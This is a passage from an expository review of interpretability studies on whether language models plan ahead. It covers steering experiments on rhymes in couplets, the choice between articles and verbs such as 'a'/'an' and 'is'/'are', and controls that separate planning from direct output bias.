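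| Original rhyme | Off | Near 100% | Near 60% |
| New rhyme | Off | Not reported | Not reported |

With steering on, the model was equally likely to reach the new rhyme whether it continued from words it had written for the old rhyme or from words it had written under steering. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the model lacks strong backward planning.

In the second row, the original rhyme became rarer after the steered words, which could mean that these words no longer prepared for it. But the researchers had steered only couplets that the model had already rhymed, and they point out that this inflates the figure of nearly 100%. Suppose a model rhymes 60 of 100 couplets and we keep only those 60. If it finishes them again from its own words, it will rhyme nearly all of them, because we selected couplets it had rhymed. If we replace its words with words unrelated to the rhyme, it should fall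 back to its usual 60%. The whole drop can therefore appear even if the original words did nothing to prepare for the rhyme.

The preparation test would fill the third row. Steering stayed on in the first row, so if it was strong, it could have hidden what the words contributed, as in the example above. This is possible even though the overall rate for the new rhyme was far below 100%. Steering may have been strong enough in some couplets to produce the new rhyme after any words, and failed in the others. Such failures are likely because Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of those features. The words would make no difference to the count in either kind of couplet.

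Still, another of their experiments supports the negative result. The models retrieve the rhyme late in the line, when features that mark an approaching line end become active. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied these features by 5 after the first three tokens of the second line. Every model except the smallest then produced a rhyme more than two tokens early, and often several rhymes, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they set the same features to a strongly negative value throughout the second line, these larger models produced the right rhyme less than 20% of the time, though their lines remained fluent. Since activating these features can bring the rhyme early, the rhyme probably doesn't depend much on the words before it.

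The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed slight signs of preparation. After the steered words, they reached the new rhyme a little more often, and the original rhyme a little less often, than the smaller models' results would suggest. Hanna and Ameisen describe this only as a trend in the right direction.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The two papers seem to disagree. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, whereas Hanna and Ameisen find that even large models seldom plan far ahead. Different models can't explain the disagreement, because both teams tested Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

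The measurements differ in ways that could produce both results from the same behaviour:

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen, new rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Deleted | Present |
| Intervention while the model finishes the line | None | Steering toward the new rhyme |
| Comparison | Steered lines against unsteered lines and against chance | Steered words against the original words of the same couplet |
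| How they steered | Average difference between activations, at the best layer and position | Transcoder features for rhyme sounds |

Deleting the first line makes Maar and colleagues' measure sensitive to slight hints. The model then has no earlier rhyme to use, only the words of the current line, and a single word such as "golden" or "every" can be enough to lift a rhyme family above chance. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model has full access to the rhyme sound, so a hint from the words adds little. A model that mostly retrieves its rhyme late, and picks one or two words to fit it, would score above chance on the first measure but show no difference on the second.

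On that reading, the findings are compatible, and the dispute is partly about how much preparation counts as planning. Maar and colleagues accept any rise in the odds of the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen want a context that clearly favours the new rhyme more than the old context does, and their conclusion is about planning across a whole line. The findings would conflict if the Qwen-3 lines that Hanna and Ameisen steered also failed the regeneration test. Running that test on them would need no new steering, only the removal of the first line and the last word.

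When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma3 27B's attention to either the first line's last word or the line break, its lines still passed the regeneration test reasonably often, but the rate was highest when the model could attend to both. This suggests that the words that prepare for the rhyme depend on information stored at the end of the first line, as they should if the model uses a record of the rhyme while it writes the second line. The result doesn't show how early in the second line the model uses that record.

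### Steering toward a word in a story

In a couplet, the existing rhyme competes with the injected one. Hanna and Ameisen therefore also steered toward single words in prose, which doesn't require a particular ending. They searched their couplet circuits for features that promote the rhyme word and are active before the model writes it. For each model, they picked the ten words with the most such features. They then gave the model 100 fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and multiplied the features for one of the words by 3, 5 or 7.

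An output had to contain the target word, be coherent up to that word, and have wording that had changed to accommodate the word. A program checked for the word, and a Claude model judged coherence. The researchers judged the coherence of 100 outputs themselves and agreed with Claude on 80% of them. Most of the disagreements were over incoherent outputs that Claude had judged coherent. The researchers found Claude's judgements of accommodation unreliable, so they discarded outputs that were identical to the unsteered text up to the target word, then read 100 outputs per model and judged accommodation themselves.

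In the best outputs, the words before the injected word seem to prepare for it. Without steering, one story about a girl on a walk continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". Steered toward "night", it continued "She saw a cat in the night". Steering toward "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream", and steering toward "own" produced "her own". The words "in the" and "recurring" lead into the injected words and did not appear in the unsteered text.

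In the worst outputs, the injected word crowds out everything else. After "Once upon a time, there was a", one model would have written about a young girl named Lily. Steered toward "day", it wrote "there was a day when all the day of day day day". Hanna and Ameisen count this as coherent up to the target but not as accommodation, because "day" only replaced "young". Jacopin's example in verse is similar, with "around" appearing at the start of a line.

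Larger models produced the target word and accommodated it more often, but they were no more coherent than smaller ones. Even in Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of outputs met all three criteria, averaged over the three strengths. A single well-chosen strength might do better, because a low strength often fails to produce the word, while a high one produces it where it doesn't fit or produces nothing else.

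These criteria are less demanding than the preparation test. If an output contains "night" and is coherent up to that point, the words before "night" must suit it at least grammatically. The third criterion adds only that the suitable words are new. The injection may have made the model write "in the" in order to reach "night". Alternatively, the model may have continued its story until it reached a phrase that could end in "night", and the injection then supplied the word. In the cat story, the second explanation requires a reason why the model wrote "in" instead of "and", which could be ordinary variation between runs. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing the probability of "in the" at that point with and without the injection. They could also run a control in which they steer toward an unrelated feature, then read the outputs for "accommodation" without knowing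 which outputs came from which condition.

A test with nouns such as "accountant" is also evidence against preparation in prose, since steering often produced the noun but seldom the "a" or "an" before it. For the outputs that do work, Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features may make stock phrases ending in the target word more likely, such as "in the night". The model would then be planning two or three words ahead, not a whole line. They are rather uncertain about this. The published lines from Claude 3.5 Haiku fit the same explanation, since "like a rabbit" is also a stock phrase.

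### Ability and use

Even if every rewritten line prepared for the injected word, the injection could have induced the planning. Language models learn to fit each word to the ones around it, so a good model can write toward almost any target imposed on it. Injecting "green" is like giving the model a hidden instruction to end the line on "green". Following that instruction well would show that the model can write toward a known ending, but not that it chooses endings in advance without an injection.

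Larger models accommodate injected words better, but they are also better at continuing text of every kind, so this trend should appear even if larger models planned no more than smaller ones. Hanna and Ameisen offer another explanation, which concerns unaided writing. The features they steered came from the models' own couplet circuits, and larger models had more of these features. But the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, so on most couplets the models either lacked the ability to plan or didn't use it.

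The same doubt applies to Gemma-3-27B, because Ma and Rui changed its rhymes by inserting another poem's activations at the line break. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph for "like" is the best evidence that the model uses its planning features, because it traces an influence from "rabbit" on an earlier word in a run without intervention, but it covers only one word in one couplet.

Training may explain why a model could be able to plan backward but seldom do so. During pre-training, a model predicts each token of a text that somebody else wrote, given the correct earlier tokens. If it would have written "a" where the text has "an", it incurs a small loss on that token, but its next prediction still follows "an", so the model never has to finish a line that it began badly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan backward, and that a model trained by reinforcement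 learning on its own output may face more, because it has to continue from the words it has already written.

Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions of their models generally scored higher on the planning measures than the base versions, which would fit this idea. But the tuned models also rhymed more reliably, and all the rhyming measures in the study rise and fall together. The tuning may have taught the models to prepare for their rhymes, or only to rhyme more often. In the second case, the words before the rhyme would score higher because more lines had a rhyme to lead up to.

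## Articles and verbs chosen before the planned word

In a line such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", topic bias can explain the words before "green" because they share its subject. Function words such as "a", "an", "is" and "are" make a better test of planning because they aren't tied to a topic. A general push toward finance, for example, should not make a model prefer "an" to "a". That choice depends on the first sound of the next word, which the model has not yet written.

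### Three agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen built three sets of prompts for the Qwen-3 models. Each prompt leads to a predictable word, and the model must first write a short word that agrees with it.

| Task | Example prompt | Next word | Planned word | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" | an | accountant | 458 |
| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | is | 1 | 360 |
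| el/la | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 |

On the a/an task, every model chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did so by always writing "a". Accuracy on "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80% at 14 billion. On is/are, the two smallest models failed whenever the answer was "is", the 4-billion model scored just below chance, and the models with 8 billion or more parameters were perfect. No model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right.

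The small models could do the arithmetic but did not use the answer in time to choose correctly between "is" and "are". When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. The small models gave the right number even when given the wrong verb, producing text like "there are 1 dog".

### Zeroing and amplifying the features

In the attribution graphs for a/an, features for "accountant" are active on "is", before the model writes the article. These feed into features that promote "accountant", which in turn feed into features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last token before the article and either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

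A model could also produce "an" without representing the noun. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied "next-token neurons", whose output weights match one vocabulary item. They cite earlier work that isolated such a neuron for "an", and they found attention heads that activate next-token neurons only in particular contexts. A head that recognised "handles financial records" could in principle activate an "an" neuron directly, just as a model could improvise a rhyme without planning it.

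Hanna and Ameisen tested this by intervening on the planning features. On prompts that a model got right, they set the features to zero, which lowered the probability of the right article. On prompts that it got wrong, they multiplied the features by 5, which greatly raised that probability, with somewhat larger gains in larger models. Both effects occurred almost entirely on prompts that call for "an".

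One reason for the asymmetry is that "a" is the default. *Automated Postediting of Documents* reports that, in 40 megabytes of *Wall Street Journal* text, "a" made up 28.2% of articles and "an" 4.6%, a ratio of about six to one. Suppose a model starts from these odds, so that the log-odds of "an" are −1.8, and the feature for the coming noun adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The amounts below are invented.

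| Noun and its push on the log-odds of "an" | Right article, no intervention | Feature set to zero | Feature multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "accountant", +3 | 77% | 14% | nearly 100% |
| "accountant", +1 | 31% | 14% | 96% |
| "banker", −3 | 99% | 86% | nearly 100% |

Without the "banker" feature, the model defaults to "a", which is correct anyway. So the model may represent the coming noun equally well in "a" and "an" prompts, even though interventions mainly change its output on "an" prompts. There were also few "a" prompts for multiplying by 5 to correct, since the models rarely got them wrong.

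Zeroing features only where the model succeeded and multiplying them only where it failed creates a bias, because any disturbance can only lower accuracy in the first test and only raise it in the second. Hanna and Ameisen controlled for this by intervening on the same number of randomly chosen features that were active on the last token. Zeroing random features occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying them did not improve it.

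These experiments are better evidence about unaided writing than the couplet experiments are, for two reasons. Zeroing a feature removes it, whereas a negative multiple also pushes the model away from the word. Multiplying a feature by 5 has an effect only if the feature is already active, so a gain means that the model had represented the noun on its own, if too weakly. The experiments don't depend on the researcher choosing a target, so induced planning is a poor explanation of them.

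The middle-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had far fewer planning features active when they got an "an" prompt wrong than when they got one right. The two smallest models seldom had any, and the 14-billion model had many whether it was right or wrong. The same interventions had little effect on the Spanish choice between "el" and "la", where Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features to change. They suggest this is because Qwen-3 is not very capable in Spanish.

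### The direct route

The "accountant" feature could raise the odds of "an" without anything that deserves to be called preparation. Some other part of the model recognises that an article is due and raises both "a" and "an". The "accountant" feature, with activation z and direction d, adds z·d to the residual stream on the token "is". The gap between the two articles' scores then changes by roughly

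z d · (u_an − u_a)

where u_an and u_a are the output directions of the two words. If d happens to point slightly more toward "an" than toward "a", which is plausible for a word that so often follows "an", this small push decides the matter. No later part of the model has to work out which article "accountant" needs. The feature would be a next-token bias toward "an" as well as a representation of the noun.

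To isolate the planning features' direct effect on the output, Hanna and Ameisen changed these features again but froze all the model's other features at their original values. Zeroing the planning features did less harm than before, and multiplying them by 5 lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. The large gains in the unfrozen experiment must therefore have come through later features that respond to "accountant".

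The control supports an indirect route but doesn't identify it. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the effect to the features that promote "a" or "an", which the attribution graphs place between the noun and the output, and this is the most likely reading. The direct effect is not always negligible, however. The frozen interventions had somewhat more effect in is/are than in a/an, and in a test on Chinese they had about half the effect of the unfrozen ones.

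The Chinese test used measure words, which stand between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, then suppressed the planning features of one sentence and injected those of another. The share of outputs that matched the intended measure word rose with model size, from 20% to 52%. Chinese has many measure words, so producing the right one is harder than switching "a" to "an". But some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, which may explain the stronger direct route and makes topic bias a possible explanation again.

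In later work, Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found an influence on article choice that acts much closer to the output. In three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, they trained a linear map to predict the model's state just after an article from its state just before it. In late layers, the word that followed the article was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. They then found the direction that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from words beginning with a consonant sound, and mapped it back to the position before the article. Replacing the state's value along that direction with the average value for the other article flipped the model's choice in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layer. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it flipped the choice in 86% of cases.

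The flips occur at natural steering strengths, so they don't depend on extreme steering, but they occur only in the final layers. In the Italian model that Kim and Lee tested, steering after the last layer flipped "un" and "uno" in 66% of cases. After that point the model only converts its state into word scores, so this effect comes entirely from biasing the output directly.

Their map also can't show which choice comes first. The state after "an" predicts only words that begin with a vowel sound, so a direction meaning "the next word is 'an'" would predict a vowel sound just as well as a direction for the noun's sound. Kim and Lee's result fits the last step of Hanna and Ameisen's route, from the sound to the article. The interventions on the noun's features support the first step, from the noun to the sound.

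### The planned word without its article

If the planning features were enough to make a model prepare for a noun, injecting them into other text should produce both the noun and its article. When Hanna and Ameisen steered on the a/an features in children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom its article.

They cite this as more evidence against the direct route, since a feature that pushed straight toward "an" should have produced the article as well. It is also evidence against a general claim that the features are sufficient, because they produced the noun but not the article before it. In the original prompts, "Someone who … is" already calls for an article, and the noun only determines whether it is "a" or "an". The features seem able to determine which article appears, but not to make the model use one when the sentence doesn't call for it.

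The count understates how well the models prepared for the noun, by an unknown amount, because "the accountant" and "her accountant" are also good English but contain neither "a" nor "an". In the *Wall Street Journal* text, two thirds of the articles were "the". It would be fairer to take every output in which the noun appeared and count how often the words before it fit.

The main zeroing experiments measured the probability of the article. They don't establish that the model also needed its early "accountant" features to write "accountant", because it can reread the description after writing the article and work out the noun again. The evidence here is therefore stronger for backward planning than for forward planning, the reverse of the couplet results.

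### Whether "an accountant" is one unit

Models often write a single word as several tokens. To write the first token of a long name, a model must in some sense represent the whole name, but few people would call that planning. Perhaps "an accountant" works the same way, as a stored phrase that begins with "an".

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also choose "is" before "1" in "there is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be a stored phrase. Setting the planning features to zero lowered the probability of "is" in this case too, and multiplying them raised it.

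This answers the objection for long phrases but is weaker for short ones, because "is 1" could itself be a common pair, and the models had clear planning features mostly for small numbers, above all for 1. Choosing the verb also requires little information about the answer, only whether it is one or more than one.

An experiment by Kim and Lee better answers the objection that models choose the article from stored phrases. They used a reserved token that appears nowhere in the models' training text, so the models could not have stored a phrase containing it. They gave the token an artificial embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a token when it enters the model. They sampled 500 such embeddings from the distribution of real nouns and varied each one only along the direction for whether a word starts with a consonant or a vowel sound. Then they placed the token in a Chinese sentence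 meaning "I saw a …" and had the models translate it into English. As the embedding moved from the consonant end to the vowel end, the models' preferred article changed from "a" to "an".

But the noun was already in the prompt, so the model could look back at it and read off its sound, just as an improvising model looks back at a rhyme word. The experiment shows that the article depends on a general property of the noun, but not how a model chooses a noun it hasn't been given. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must find the noun itself, but the noun is familiar and the model could be using a stored phrase. A test could address both problems by requiring the model to infer an unfamiliar noun from a description. For example, one could teach a model an invented word for an object and then describe the object.

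### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested articles with the steering method they had used for rhymes. They chose ten pairs of nouns from the same category, one needing "an" and one needing "a", such as "elephant" and "whale", and steered each pair in both directions. For each noun, they averaged activations over 13 questions that suggest it. They tested all 23 models on other questions that suggested one noun, and on neutral ones such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

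They tried steering at the question mark, the line break after it and the last word before it, and kept the best layer and position for each model. The last word was usually the best position, but the question mark was best for the Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions. Steering made the target noun more frequent, although on the suggestive questions it reached only a fraction of the rate at which the models gave that noun unaided. In all 23 models, steering also shifted the article toward the one the target noun takes. For example, steering from "elephant" toward "whale" lowered the share of "an" and raised the share of "a".

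The text "Answer:" comes between the steered token and the article, so the effect could reach the article only through attention. This is an advantage over Hanna and Ameisen's task, where the features act on the token right before the article, but the design also has two weaknesses.

Every question in one group leads to "an" and every question in the other leads to "a". The average difference between the groups may therefore encode the coming article as well as the noun, and steering could change the article directly. The article could then change the noun, because "a" makes "elephant" less likely and "whale" more likely. Vectors built from questions with plural answers, such as "elephants" and "whales", would not encode an article.

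Steering at the last word of the question also has the same problem as steering at the last word of a couplet's first line. It may change how the model interprets the question. A model that worked out its answer only after reading "Answer:" would then answer the altered question and choose an article to match.

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B tries to separate the verb from the answer. The questions ask, for instance, how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and the answer begins "Now there". Maar and colleagues steered at the question mark between questions with the answer 1 and questions with the answer 3:

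| Right answer | Verb changed to fit the other answer | Number changed to the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

On the question about keys, whose answer is 3, steering made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. As a control, the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1". So the verb alone didn't change the number, and the steering must have changed something about the answer itself. They call this suggestive evidence of planning.

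The first row points the other way, since steering often changed "is" to "are" but never changed the answer to 3. In those cases, the vector seems to have changed only the verb. The second row is also weak evidence, because there were only ten test questions for each answer. If the question about keys was one of them, its 93% accounts for nearly all of the 9.4% average. The control may not hold for other models either. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied a wrong "is" to Qwen-3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, those models tended to write "1" after it.

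### One token ahead

"Accountant" is two tokens after "is", so the article task meets Hanna and Ameisen's condition for forward planning by the smallest possible margin.

The short distance matters because ordinary next-token prediction already calls for a forecast of the noun. If the model knows that an article comes next, the chance that it is "an" is

P(an) = the sum of P(noun) over all nouns that begin with a vowel sound

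Suppose that a model gives the next noun a 70% probability of being "accountant", 20% of being "bookkeeper" and 10% of being "auditor". It should then give "an" a probability of 80%. Training only on next-token prediction rewards this, and the model can do it without settling on one noun. Choosing "an" rules out "bookkeeper" but leaves both "accountant" and "auditor" possible. The noun features may be what Wu, Morris and Levine call breadcrumbs, which help predict the next token and are also useful for a later one.

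In a couplet, by contrast, the first words of a line are compatible with almost any rhyme, so looking ahead to the rhyme improves their prediction very little. Training therefore rewards a model much more for looking ahead when it chooses an article than for preparing for a rhyme eight tokens away.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's verse, the distance between the planning features and the planned word helped to identify planning. Here the features act on the token right before the article, so the freezing control has to provide that evidence by showing that the noun influences the article through intermediate features.

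Articles and verbs also give little evidence of which word the model has planned. They rule out topic bias better than "meadow" or "verdant" can, but "an" fits thousands of nouns and "are" fits every number above one. Kim and Lee could change the article by changing only the representation of a sound, much as steering toward a rhyme family changes a line's ending without selecting a specific word.

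Choosing an article or verb to agree with a word planned one token ahead meets the definition of backward planning, and there is good evidence that models do this unaided. But this ability is weak evidence that a model plans whole lines, because the 14-billion-parameter model handled "an" well but showed no strong sign of preparing for its rhymes.
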